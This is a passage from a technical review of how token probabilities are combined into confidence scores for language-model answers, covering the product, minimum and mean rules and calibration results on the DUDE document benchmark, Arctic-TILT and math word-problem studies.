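The product is the right score if the goal is to measure the probability of the exact string. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated for the reference text and only one wording counts as correct, the product is the probability that the answer is right. The product doesn't require tokens to be independent, because each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account, although *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) describes it as assuming independence. Its weakness is that it includes the probability of only one wording of the answer.

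Using the minimum token score as the answer's confidence assumes that one token decides whether the answer is right and that uncertainty about the others doesn't matter. This fits an invoice total with one smudged digit. *Functional Entropy*, which tests confidence scores on model-written code, gives the same rationale, that one low-confidence token may mean the whole output is unreliable. *Confidence, Not Perplexity* (2025) calls the minimum a "weakest link" detector, although it applies the minimum to its own token score instead of the raw probability.

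When one digit is uncertain and every other token has a probability of 1, the minimum equals the product. The two differ when several tokens are uncertain. If two digits each have a probability of 0.7, the minimum is 0.7 and the product is 0.49. The second digit's probability is conditional on the first digit, so it adds another chance of error, and the product is the better estimate of the probability that an amount is correct.

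Averaging makes sense when the evidence is spread over many tokens and no single one is decisive. In the mathematical solutions that Ma and colleagues studied, for example, the right and wrong ones differed by small amounts over the whole text. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) makes a similar case for robots, whose models write movements as tokens. It uses the arithmetic mean by default and suggests that a single low-probability token may not mean a real risk of failure. A robot can often pick up a cup by a slightly different path, but one wrong digit makes an invoice total wrong.

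The arithmetic mean is the chance that the model would produce the same token again if one token of the answer were picked at random and redrawn. For answer A, that chance is 0.917. A reviewer wants to know whether the whole amount is right, which is a much stronger condition than reproducing one random token. The geometric mean is the probability each token would have if all were equally likely and the product stayed the same. Neither mean is the chance that the whole answer is right.

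### A list, a date, a name and a refusal

These assumptions are easier to judge on the kinds of answers that documents produce. All the probabilities below are hypothetical.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of companies, no weak token | 24 at 0.98 | 0.616 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| List of companies, one doubtful name | 23 at 0.99, one at 0.40 | 0.317 | 0.40 | 0.953 | 0.965 |
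| Date | five at 0.99, one at 0.60 | 0.571 | 0.60 | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| Rare surname in four pieces | 0.75, 0.97, 0.98, 0.90 | 0.642 | 0.75 | 0.895 | 0.900 |
| "Not answerable" | 0.55, 1, 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.819 | 0.850 |

The minimum separates the two lists most clearly, at 0.98 and 0.40. Both means put them within 0.03 of each other, so both lists would pass a review threshold of 0.95. The product also ranks the doubtful list lower, but it gives the other list only 0.616, less than the surname's score, because it multiplies 24 scores slightly below 1. If one wrong company makes the list useless, the minimum suits this case best. If a list counts as correct when most of its items match, one doubtful name matters less and the means are easier to defend.

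None of the four rules takes account of a token's meaning or position, as the date example shows. Suppose a letter is dated 4-29-58 and the model writes "April 29, 1958". The token at 0.60 could be "April", because the model also gave some probability to starting with "4". That doubt is about format and doesn't affect whether the date is right. Or the token could be "29", because the model might have read the day as "24". Every rule gives both answers the same score because the six probabilities are the same.

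The minimum can be too low for rare names, as Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lowest Span Confidence*. A correct name that is unusual, or that the tokenizer splits oddly, can contain a low-probability piece. In the table, the rare surname has a minimum of 0.75. If another answer is the common surname "Smith", written as a single token at 0.85, the minimum and the product both rank the rare name below it, while the mean and geometric mean rank it above. This may be less of a problem for document questions than for questions answered from memory, since the name is usually on the page to copy.

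Once the model has written "Not", the rest of "Not answerable" follows automatically. The product and the minimum keep the first token's score of 0.55, but the arithmetic and geometric means raise it to above 0.8. If the model instead refused in a nine-token sentence, with the same 0.55 at the start and 1 for the rest, the arithmetic mean would be 0.95, which is 0.10 higher than for "Not answerable" only because the refusal is longer.

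The minimum and the product can also err in the other direction, understating the model's confidence that there is no answer. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "Not", 0.35 to "None" and 0.10 to an actual amount. The total probability of no answer is 0.90, but both rules give 0.55. Telling the model to use one fixed wording for refusals should reduce this problem.

### Easy tokens and long answers

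The next table shows how length affects the scores. The columns for the means assume one doubtful token with a probability of 0.55 and the rest at 1. The product column assumes 0.98 for every token. The last column assumes each token independently has a 5% chance of falling below 0.7 for a harmless reason, such as a choice between two wordings.

| Tokens | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product | Chance that the minimum is below 0.7 |
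|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.886 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.978 | 0.971 | 0.668 | 64% |
| 50 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.364 | 92% |

The means rise with length because easy tokens dilute the effect of a low-confidence one. *Calibrated Interpretation* (2022) describes this in models that translate requests into computer programs. Much of a program is syntax that the model can hardly get wrong, so one low-confidence token is "washed out" by the others. The syntax in an invoice system's JSON output has the same effect.

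Peng and colleagues show that changing one token's probability can't move the arithmetic mean of n tokens by more than 1/n. This protects a good answer from one odd formatting token, but it also means that with a threshold of 0.95, one token alone can't get an answer of more than 20 tokens rejected, even if its probability is zero. The geometric mean has no such limit, since one probability near zero pulls the score towards zero.

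The difference between the arithmetic and geometric means may matter less in practice than it seems. Software that always picks the most probable token seldom picks one with a probability near zero. If two digits share nearly all the probability, the one picked has a probability of at least about 0.5. One such token among 20, with the others at 1, still leaves the geometric mean at 0.966. Both means would let the answer through a threshold of 0.95, even though it is about as likely to be wrong as right.

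A high arithmetic mean therefore says little about the probability of a long answer as a whole. An inequality in Peng and colleagues' appendix gives the possible range for n tokens with an arithmetic mean of a:

1 − n(1 − a) ≤ product ≤ aⁿ

For answer A, the product must lie between 0.50 and 0.59. For a 20-token answer with a mean token score of 0.95, the product can be anything from 0 to 0.36.

The product and the minimum tend to give longer answers lower scores. The product shrinks with each uncertain token, and the minimum tends to fall because a longer answer has more chances to include a low-scoring token. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) traces complaints about the length bias of joint probabilities back to earlier work on text generation, where models favoured outputs that were too short.

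Some of this penalty is justified. If every token in a list has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, and one wrong token makes the whole list wrong, then a list of 20 tokens is right only 67% of the time, which is what the product gives. The penalty is not justified when the extra tokens are only filler.

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), a study of how well language models cope with typing errors, argues that only the geometric mean keeps scores comparable across answer lengths, because the standard score for a whole sequence is a sum of token log probabilities and dividing it by the number of tokens puts every answer on the same scale. This makes the average doubt per token comparable, but a reviewer has to decide about whole answers. If one digit has a probability of 0.5 and every other token has a probability of 1, the geometric mean is 0.89 for a six-token answer and 0.97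 for a 20-token one, although the probability of the whole answer is 0.5 in both cases.

All these effects are smaller when answers are short. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found that adjusting for length made only minor and inconsistent differences on short answers about images, although token probabilities were just one part of its score. Most DUDE answers are only a few tokens long, so the choice of aggregation rule should matter most for lists and longer phrases.

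### The level of the scores and their order

Changing the aggregation rule can change how high the confidence scores are overall, which affects the expected calibration error (ECE). It can also change which answers score higher than others, which affects the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Published comparisons often don't separate these effects.

The level effect is easiest to see when all answers have the same number of tokens. The product is then the geometric mean raised to a fixed power, so both rules rank the answers in the same order. Suppose half of a system's answers have a geometric mean of 0.98 and are correct 80% of the time, and the other half have a geometric mean of 0.90 and are correct 60% of the time.

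| | Geometric mean | Product, 6 tokens | Product, 12 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the 80% group | 0.98 | 0.886 | 0.785 |
| Score of the 60% group | 0.90 | 0.531 | 0.282 |
| ECE | 0.240 | 0.077 | 0.166 |

With six-token answers, switching from the geometric mean to the product cuts the ECE by two thirds. The ECE falls because the geometric mean was overconfident and the product happened to be lower by about the right amount. The AURC is unchanged, so the system is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With 12-token answers, the product is too low and leaves the second group badly underconfident.

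The four rules' scores always fall in the same order, so moving from the arithmetic mean towards the product can only lower a system's average confidence. If a model is overconfident, any rule that gives lower scores can reduce its ECE without adding information, and multiplying every score by 0.8 might reduce it just as much.

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* reports results that fit this explanation. The next table shows ECE averaged over three question sets, with 200 questions from each. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over several rounds. The other two models write from left to right.

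| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.434 | 0.433 | 0.360 |
| Dream-7B | 0.321 | 0.319 | 0.335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.322 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.211 | 0.187 | 0.567 |

Using the minimum token score improved calibration for LLaDA, which had the highest ECE under both means. For LLaMA-3, the minimum gave three times the ECE of the geometric mean because it made the model severely underconfident. Some of the outputs were worked solutions to mathematics problems, and a long solution nearly always contains at least one unlikely token. For the two diffusion models, AUROC stayed between 0.62 and 0.77 under every definition of confidence. The paper takes this as a sign that the ranking is stable, but a range that wide could include a useful difference between definitions.

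The code-summarization paper prefers the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean because it consistently gave better calibration. The paper explains that high token probabilities affect the geometric mean less, which reduces the risk of overconfidence. This reason concerns the level of confidence, not how well the scores rank outputs. *Calibrated Interpretation* adopted the minimum because it usually had a lower ECE than the mean, which made some models highly overconfident. The minimum may also have ranked the programs better, since high-scoring tokens can't offset a low-scoring one, but ECE can't show that. *Arctic-TILT* (Borchmann, Halama and colleagues, 2024) also chose the minimum over the geometric mean, for a document model, because it did better in tests.

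A score can also rank answers usefully even if its values can't be read as probabilities. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested nine confidence scores on questions about medical images. They didn't report ECE for the average log-probability because that score isn't a probability. Its exponential, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, would at least lie between 0 and 1. On one set of questions, they looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers to 20% with a statistical guarantee. They could accept 11.5% of answers using the average log-probability, compared with 7.6% using the score with the lowest ECE.

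An evaluator can test whether a rule adds information by comparing AURC or AUROC on the same answers, or by recalibrating each rule's scores before comparing ECE. A single recalibration curve can correct a difference in level, but it can't turn the product into the geometric mean when answers vary in length, because the product is the geometric mean raised to the power of the answer's token count.

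### Rules between the extremes

Several rules give a weak token extra weight without depending on it entirely, and the simplest are other power means. For answer A, setting the exponent α to −1 gives the harmonic mean, 0.874, and setting it to −10 gives 0.657, much closer to the minimum of 0.55. An engineer could choose α using labelled answers, though the best value would be hard to estimate with short answers and few errors.

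A low quantile, such as the tenth percentile of an answer's token probabilities, ignores the few lowest tokens. In a long text, this removes isolated unusual tokens. In the 24-token list, it would also remove the doubtful name and give a score of 0.99, and in a six-token answer it is nearly the same as the minimum. scorio includes related rules from DeepConf, a 2025 method by Fu and colleagues. These rules use the last part of an output or its least confident groups of tokens. DeepConf scores long reasoning, where a group can be large enough to average out noise.

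Qiao and colleagues average the token probabilities within each word, then average each pair of neighbouring words and take the lowest pair as the score. If every word in the company list has two tokens, the doubtful word averages 0.695 and its pair averages 0.84. This is well below the arithmetic mean of 0.965 but far above the minimum of 0.40, so one odd token lowers the score less than it would under the minimum, and a real doubt is still visible.

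However, the method works poorly for invoice totals. It treats any text without spaces as one word, so "$4,318.50" is a single word with no neighbour. Its score is therefore the arithmetic mean of its token scores, and averaging still dilutes the low score of a doubtful digit. For amounts, the system would need windows of tokens or characters.

Learned weights address the problem with the date, where the fixed rules can't tell a doubt about format from a doubt about the day. One general form is:

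score = e^(w₁ ln p₁ + … + wₙ ln pₙ)

Giving every token a weight of 1 produces the product, and giving each 1/n produces the geometric mean. The minimum puts a weight of 1 on the least likely token and 0 on the rest. A learned rule could give "29" a high weight and "April" a low one. MARS, which Bakman and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a separate model to estimate how much each part of an answer contributes to its meaning, and weights the token probabilities accordingly. If that model was trained on general questions, it might give too little weight to a decimal point in an invoice, where it matters more than in most sentences.

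Selecting tokens is a cruder form of weighting, with weights of 0 and 1. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) examines a method called UQAC, which selects a chain of relevant tokens and multiplies their probabilities. The score depends on both the number of tokens selected and their probabilities. Multiplying more probabilities tends to lower the score, so if scores were too high, calibration could improve because of the number of tokens alone.

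## Calibration results on the DUDE benchmark

*Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation* introduced the DUDE benchmark in 2023 and reported the first calibration results on it. The models it tested are now several generations old, so their accuracy is mainly of historical interest, but their confidence results are still among the few available for this kind of question.

Van Landeghem (2023), in *Supplementary Materials*, prints the code that computed the confidence scores. For all models that generate their answers, the code multiplies the token probabilities (the product rule), so these baselines tend to give long answers lower confidence scores. For models that copy their answers, it multiplies the probabilities of the start and end positions.

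In one hand-picked example from the supplement, T5-2D, a generating model, correctly answered "New Delhi, India" when asked where a document had been printed, but with a confidence of only 0.09. In another, it answered "4" with a confidence of 0.69 when asked how many pages had a signature, but the correct answer was 2. The product rule may explain part of the difference, since the place name takes several tokens and "4" probably takes one. Longformer, a copying model whose score always uses two probabilities, gave the same place name 0.72. T5-2D may also have given the place name a lower probability per token.

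According to a comment in the code, it drops the end token, but it actually removes only the last position of each batch of answers. In a batch of several questions, only the longest answer loses its end token. The same answer can therefore get a slightly different score depending on which other questions are in the batch. The effect should be small when the model assigns the end token a high probability.

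### The 2023 baselines

The table shows eight of the baselines on the full test set. The DUDE paper multiplies all three measures by 100, so an ECE of 10.82 is an average gap of 10.82 percentage points, and an AURC of 41.09 is 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1. T5 is a general model that turns input text into output text. T5-2D adds the position of each word on the page, and HiVT5 also uses the page images.

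| Model | Maximum input, in tokens | Trained on DUDE | ANLS | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 4,096 | no | 26.27 | 30.14 | 44.22 |
| Longformer | 4,096 | no | 27.14 | 27.59 | 44.59 |
| T5-base | 512 | yes | 37.41 | 10.82 | 41.09 |
| T5-base | 8,192 | yes | 41.80 | 17.33 | 49.53 |
| T5-2D-base | 512 | yes | 37.10 | 10.85 | 41.46 |
| T5-2D-base | 8,192 | yes | 42.10 | 17.00 | 48.83 |
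| T5-2D-large | 8,192 | yes | 46.06 | 14.40 | 35.70 |
| HiVT5 | 20,480 | yes | 23.06 | 11.91 | 54.35 |

T5-base with 512 tokens had the lowest ECE, while T5-2D-large had the highest accuracy and the lowest AURC. HiVT5 had a lower ECE than T5-2D-large but half its accuracy and by far the worst AURC in the table. Anyone choosing among these models by ECE alone could easily have picked one that was wrong most of the time.

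Giving the base models longer input raised their accuracy but worsened their calibration. Raising T5-base's input limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens increased its ANLS by 4.4 points and its ECE by 6.5 points. T5-2D-base changed by almost the same amounts. The increases in ECE are far larger than the sampling noise on a test set of this size.

T5-base's AURC also got worse with the longer input, rising from 41.09 to 49.53. This is more surprising because the model made fewer errors, and higher accuracy normally lowers AURC. Its confidence scores must therefore have become much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

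The DUDE paper reports the loss of calibration without explaining it. Training settings may be the cause for T5-base, whose two versions used different optimizers and learning rates. But T5-2D-base also lost calibration, and its two versions used the same optimizer and learning rate.

Short input may also make some errors easier to detect. The average DUDE document has about 1,830 tokens, so a model limited to 512 tokens often can't read the passage that contains the answer. If it then guesses with low confidence, its confidence scores will help separate wrong answers from correct ones. A model that reads the whole document encounters more amounts and dates that could be mistaken for the answer, and it may pick a wrong one with high confidence. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

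Long input doesn't necessarily lead to poor confidence scores. T5-2D-large took as many input tokens as the long-input version of T5-2D-base but had more than three times as many parameters. It did better on all three measures, with an AURC 13 points lower.

### Answering page by page

The DUDE paper also compared two ways of handling documents that are too long for a model. The first joins the pages and cuts off the text at the model's limit. The second runs the model on each page separately and keeps the answer with the highest confidence. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is for joined pages and the second is for separate pages.

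| Model | ANLS | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 29.8 → 32.18 | 13.83 → 28.93 | 43.28 → 48.73 |
| BigBird | 30.67 → 29.38 | 25.07 → 50.79 | 47.2 → 56.81 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 22.61 → 25.27 | 13.19 → 31.31 | 57.11 → 58.54 |
| Longformer | 33.45 → 28.67 | 22.21 → 48.6 | 45.83 → 58.11 |
| T5, trained on another document set | 34.37 → 37.56 | 18.97 → 23.73 | 47.31 → 46.69 |
| T5-base, no document training | 25.62 → 22.21 | 20.05 → 39.47 | 62.25 → 58.89 |

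These ANLS scores match the paper's scores for its diagnostic subset of 2,462 questions, so the ECEs presumably come from that subset too. They shouldn't be compared with the ECEs for the full test set.

Answering page by page raised the ECE of all six models and roughly doubled it for BigBird and Longformer. Part of the reason is that the maximum of several noisy scores is biased upward. Suppose the answer from each page should have a confidence of 0.5, and the model's scores are independent and normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will then average about 0.63 for a six-page document and about 0.69 for a 20-page document.

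The bias therefore depends on document length. A 20-page contract would tend to get higher confidence scores than a one-page invoice even if the answers were equally reliable. This can worsen the ranking as well as the calibration, because a queue that mixes long and short documents will put too many answers from long ones near the top.

Copying models can also give a wrong answer a high score without any noise, because the softmax makes the start-position probabilities on each page add up to 1, and likewise the end-position probabilities, even if the page doesn't contain the answer. If the question asks for the date of a contract, for example, an invoice date can get nearly all the probability on a page with no other date. If the model read that page together with the one containing the contract date, the two dates would share the probability, and the score would be lower if the model found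 them similarly likely. The DUDE paper makes a related criticism, that the method assumes pages are independent.

Three of the four models with a 512-token limit were more accurate when run page by page, probably because they could then read parts of the document they would otherwise have missed. BigBird and Longformer, which could already read 4,096 tokens, became less accurate.

The AURC rose for four models but fell slightly for both versions of T5. T5-base without document training is the oddest case. Its accuracy fell and its ECE almost doubled, yet its AURC improved by more than 3 points. Its confidence scores were much too high, but they seem to have ranked its answers better.

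### The 2023 competition

From February to May 2023, DUDE was also the subject of a competition at ICDAR, a conference on document analysis. *ICDAR 2023 Competition on Document UnderstanDing of Everything*, a talk by the organizers (Van Landeghem, Tito and colleagues, 2023), describes the rules. For each question, a system had to return an answer, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a flag showing whether it declined to answer. The organizers wanted systems to lower their confidence when unsure and to avoid inventing answers to unanswerable questions.

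The DUDE competition evaluated entries with ANLS, ECE and AURC, and used AUROC to measure whether a system could detect test documents from unfamiliar domains. This differs from using AUROC to measure how well a system separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. A system could detect unfamiliar documents and still fail to identify which of its answers about an ordinary invoice were wrong.

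A team from Lenovo Research won the DUDE competition. Entries used document models such as UDOP and HiVT5 and general models such as ChatGPT and BLIP2. *ICDAR 2023 Competition on Document UnderstanDing of Everything (DUDE)* (Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the best models of the time still fell well short, even with better use of visual evidence and better handling of long documents. In their talk, the organizers describe confidence estimation and calibration as largely unexplored in this field.

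### Arctic-TILT

The strongest calibration result on DUDE with published details comes from Arctic-TILT, a model that the software company Snowflake presented in 2024. It has fewer than a billion parameters and starts from T5-large. It takes in the OCR text, each word's position on the page and features of the page image, and combines the text and image features at every encoder layer. Borchmann and colleagues fine-tuned it on 17 datasets, including DUDE. It can process documents of up to about 500 pages on a single 24 GB GPU.

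On DUDE, Arctic-TILT had an ANLS of 58.1, an ECE of 7.6 and an AURC of 25.3. GPT-4 Vision Turbo with OCR text, the best earlier system in the comparison, had an ANLS of 53.9. Arctic-TILT's ECE is well above the 3 points or so that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance, so it was still miscalibrated.

Borchmann and colleagues use the lowest token score in an answer as its confidence. They call this "empirically superior" to the geometric mean but give no figures for the comparison. They also don't specify whether the minimum gave a lower ECE, a lower AURC or both, so using the minimum may have improved only the level of the scores, not their order.

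The comparison with the 2023 baselines, which used the product, can't settle the question either. Arctic-TILT differs from T5-2D-large in aggregation rule, architecture and training data, and it can process far more text. Any of these differences could have improved its calibration. Isolating the effect of the rule would require applying the minimum, the product and both means to the same Arctic-TILT answers.

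Borchmann and colleagues also plot accuracy against confidence for about 18,000 items from 14 public and private datasets. The points lie close to the diagonal, which suggests good calibration across a much wider range of documents than DUDE covers. But the plot pools all the datasets, so overconfidence on one kind of document could cancel underconfidence on another. Some of the items may come from the same datasets as the training data. A firm with documents unfamiliar to the model can't assume its scores would be as well calibrated.

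### The "previous best" figures

Borchmann and colleagues compare Arctic-TILT with previous best results of 19.0 for ECE and 44.0 for AURC, but in 2023 other models had already done better on both measures. T5-base with 512 tokens had an ECE of 10.82, and T5-2D-large had an ECE of 14.40 and an AURC of 35.70.

Borchmann and his coauthors don't name the system or systems behind the two figures. In the DUDE paper, the T5 baseline trained on another document set had an ECE of 18.97 with joined pages, which is close to the first figure. But its AURC was 47.31, and none of the paper's baselines has an AURC of 44.0. The figures may come from the benchmark's public leaderboard or from a competition entry. Borchmann and three of his coauthors had also worked on DUDE, so they presumably knew about the baselines and may have left them out on purpose, for example to compare only with competing submissions.

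Arctic-TILT still has the better results, but by smaller margins. Its ECE is 3.2 points lower than the best baseline's, compared with 11.4 points lower than the previous best. Its AURC is 10.4 points lower, compared with 18.7.

### How much of the AURC gain comes from accuracy

Arctic-TILT also makes fewer errors than the baselines, which lowers its AURC even if its confidence scores are no better. Normalized AURC can roughly separate the effect of accuracy from that of confidence ranking. It is 0 when the answers are ranked perfectly by confidence and 1 when the ranking is random. The next table shows normalized AURC calculated from the published figures, with 1 − ANLS as the error rate.

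| Model | AURC | Lowest possible | Random order | Normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 512 tokens | 41.1 | 25.8 | 62.6 | 0.42 |
| T5-base, 8,192 tokens | 49.5 | 21.7 | 58.2 | 0.76 |
| T5-2D-large, 8,192 tokens | 35.7 | 18.2 | 53.9 | 0.49 |
| Arctic-TILT | 25.3 | 10.4 | 41.9 | 0.47 |

The confidence rankings of T5-2D-large and Arctic-TILT are both a little under halfway from perfect to random. If Arctic-TILT had ranked its answers only as well as T5-2D-large, its AURC would have been about 25.8 instead of 25.3. Arctic-TILT's AURC is 10.4 points lower than T5-2D-large's, and on this estimate about 9.9 of those points come from its higher accuracy.

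T5-base with 512 tokens has the best normalized AURC in the table, although it is the least accurate of the four. Its confidence scores may have distinguished errors from correct answers better, but its errors may also have been easier to detect. Arctic-TILT would still be the better choice for a firm because it answers many more questions correctly.

The error rates in this calculation are approximate because ANLS gives partial credit, so the true error rate should be somewhat lower than 1 − ANLS. If the answers that count as correct have an average similarity of 0.95, T5-2D-large and Arctic-TILT remain level, but the normalized AURC of both rises to 0.55, slightly more than halfway to a random order.

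The same calculation gives implausible values for some other models, which is a more serious reason for caution. T5-base without document training gets a normalized AURC of 0.01 on the full test set, which would be an almost perfect ranking, but 0.65 on the diagnostic subset. The subset is part of the full test set, so if the full set were almost perfectly ordered, the subset should be too. LayoutLMv3 has the same problem, with 0.01 and 0.53. Either 1 − ANLS is far from the real error rate for these models, or the published ANLS and AURC figures don't cover the same answers. The models in the table have more plausible values, but the same fault could affect them.

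The estimate therefore casts doubt on the idea that Arctic-TILT's lower AURC comes mainly from better confidence scores, but it isn't good enough to show which model's confidence scores are better. That would require calculating AUROC directly from the correctness and confidence of each answer.

Even Arctic-TILT's AURC, which amounts to an average error rate of about 25% over all coverages, is high for a business that pays invoices. A firm also can't tell from the AURC how many answers it could accept if it limited the error rate to, say, 1%. Van Landeghem suggests that AURC may be more meaningful for systems that are already about 90% accurate, where the risk is easier to control.

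### Few newer results include confidence

By 2026, newer accuracy figures were available for DUDE, but few published results included ECE or AURC. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, has 11 lists for DUDE, and none uses ECE or AURC as a headline measure. They use ANLS, accuracy, recall and win rate. Wizwand's *Document Understanding on DUDE* includes results from February 2026 for two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads text and images. The 32-billion-parameter version had an accuracy of 61.8% and the 235-billion-parameter version 59.1%. The list gives no measure of confidence for either.

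Wizwand is only a rough guide, because it may not list every paper that reports calibration. The accuracy figures can't be compared directly with Arctic-TILT's ANLS of 58.1, which is a different measure.

The first DUDE paper, from 2023, included GPT-3 and ChatGPT as baselines but didn't report ECE or AURC for them. Van Landeghem explains that the team didn't think of prompting the models to state their confidence until the experiments were over. They hadn't saved the conversations, and running them again would have cost too much. GPT-3 was one of the most accurate systems in the paper. With example questions in its prompt, it had an ANLS of 47.04 on the diagnostic subset, close to the 48.14 of T5-2D-large.

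## Experiments that compare aggregation rules

To isolate the effect of an aggregation rule, an experiment has to apply several rules to the same answers from the same model. Ma and colleagues did this for the two means, using five open models with three to eight billion parameters and three sets of math word problems: GSM8K (1,319 test questions), SVAMP (300) and the harder GSMHard (400). The models wrote out their reasoning and then gave a number. Ma and colleagues computed both means over the whole output, and again over only the tokens of the final number.

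### Two means on mathematics problems

The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of the five models.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Whole output, arithmetic | Whole output, geometric | Final number, arithmetic | Final number, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.171 |
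| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, SVAMP | 97.2% | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.190 |

Scoring the whole output gave better calibration (lower ECE) than scoring the final number in 29 of 30 comparisons. The paper says this held for every pair of model and question set, but its figures show one exception, the geometric mean for Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP.

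The two means never differed by more than 0.007 on the final number alone. After a page of reasoning, nearly all of the number's tokens have a probability close to 1, so it hardly matters how a rule combines them. The rules may still differ on an invoice total that a model writes without reasoning first.

When token scores were averaged over the whole output, the mean with the lower ECE depended on the dataset. For both models in the table, it was the arithmetic mean on GSM8K and SVAMP and the geometric mean on GSMHard. Across all 15 pairs, the geometric mean had the lower ECE in 11 and the arithmetic mean in four.

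### How much of the reversal is a shift in level

Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean can only lower a model's average confidence, which helps if the model is overconfident. The size of the drop can be estimated from published figures, because a model that is overconfident in every bin has an ECE equal to its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Llama-3.1-8B, which got 35.0% of GSMHard right, had an average confidence of about 0.807 with the arithmetic mean and 0.670 with the geometric mean, a drop of 0.137.

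The same drop of 0.137 would explain the opposite result on GSM8K, where accuracy is 82.4%. If the geometric mean were overconfident throughout, its ECE of 0.117 would put its average confidence at 0.941. That is impossible, because a geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic mean's ECE of 0.053 limits its average confidence to 0.877. If the geometric mean was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was 0.707. Adding back 0.137 gives 0.844 for the arithmetic mean, which is close to the accuracy.

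For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, the same calculation gives an average geometric mean of 0.940 on GSM8K, 0.939 on SVAMP and 0.938 on GSMHard, although accuracy on the three sets ranged from 81.0% to 97.2%. The arithmetic mean seems to have stayed at about 0.955. The rule with the lower ECE on each set was therefore the one whose average was closer to the model's accuracy.

The other models fit this explanation. The geometric mean did better in all nine pairs where the arithmetic mean had an ECE above 0.06, but in only two of the six pairs where the arithmetic mean was already well calibrated.

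The Brier score shows roughly how much of the improvement remains after accounting for a uniform shift in scores. It equals the square of the average gap between confidence and accuracy, plus the variance of the differences between individual scores and outcomes. Subtracting the same amount from every score changes only the first term. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, switching to the geometric mean lowered the Brier score by 0.117, from 0.416 to 0.299. If the model was overconfident in every bin, the smaller average gap accounts for 0.106 of that reduction. For Llama-3.2-3B and the DeepSeek model, it accounts for about 95% of a smaller improvement.

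Ma and colleagues instead attribute the geometric mean's advantage to its greater sensitivity to low-probability tokens. They suggest that occasional unlikely steps in a solution are evidence of a wrong answer. This could account for the rest of the improvement, but it doesn't explain why the geometric mean did so much worse for Llama-3.1-8B on the two easier sets, where unlikely steps should also indicate a wrong answer.

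Sampling settings may also have affected the size of the shift. Ma and colleagues used each model's recommended settings. Llama-3.1-8B sampled from its full probability distribution, while the other four models used settings that favour likely tokens and exclude very unlikely ones. On GSMHard, the ECE of the arithmetic and geometric means differed by 0.137 for Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.010 to 0.039 for the others. This pattern would be expected because a few very unlikely tokens lower the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean, but the models also differ in other ways.

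The choice of metric can also change which rule looks better. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the arithmetic mean had a lower average calibration error than the geometric mean but a higher maximum calibration error (the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin), 0.481 compared with 0.195. The arithmetic mean's worst bin may have held few answers.

None of these measures tests ranking by itself. This includes the ECEs after recalibration, which were nearly equal for the two means, at 0.054 and 0.056 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The study didn't test the minimum or the product, and it didn't use any documents.

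### The minimum on short answers

Qiao and colleagues compared the minimum with perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean, and with their own rule, which uses the lowest-scoring pair of neighbouring words. They measured AUROC, which doesn't change when all of a rule's scores shift up or down by the same amount. They tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters on up to 2,000 questions from each of several question sets.

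The next table shows their AUROC on each dataset, averaged over the models they tested. The RAGTruth figures instead pool all 899 responses. Natural Questions and TriviaQA contain factual questions. SQuAD and CoQA contain questions about a given passage, so they are the closest to document question answering. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. RAGTruth and FELM contain longer responses, such as summaries and explanations.

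| Questions or responses | Geometric mean | Minimum | Lowest word pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.684 | 0.757 | 0.781 |
| TriviaQA | 0.803 | 0.823 | 0.837 |
| SQuAD | 0.559 | 0.718 | 0.769 |
| CoQA | 0.509 | 0.693 | 0.760 |
| HotpotQA | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.718 |
| RAGTruth | 0.473 | 0.428 | 0.587 |
| FELM | 0.573 | 0.490 | 0.596 |

On the five question sets, the minimum beat the geometric mean in 16 of 19 comparisons, including all eight on SQuAD and CoQA. This is the best published evidence that the minimum can rank short answers better than an average. On the longer responses, the minimum did worse than the geometric mean and slightly worse than guessing.

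Some of the minimum's advantage on SQuAD and CoQA may come from how the study marked answers as correct. With the geometric mean, Llama-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.476 on SQuAD and 0.374 on CoQA. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones.

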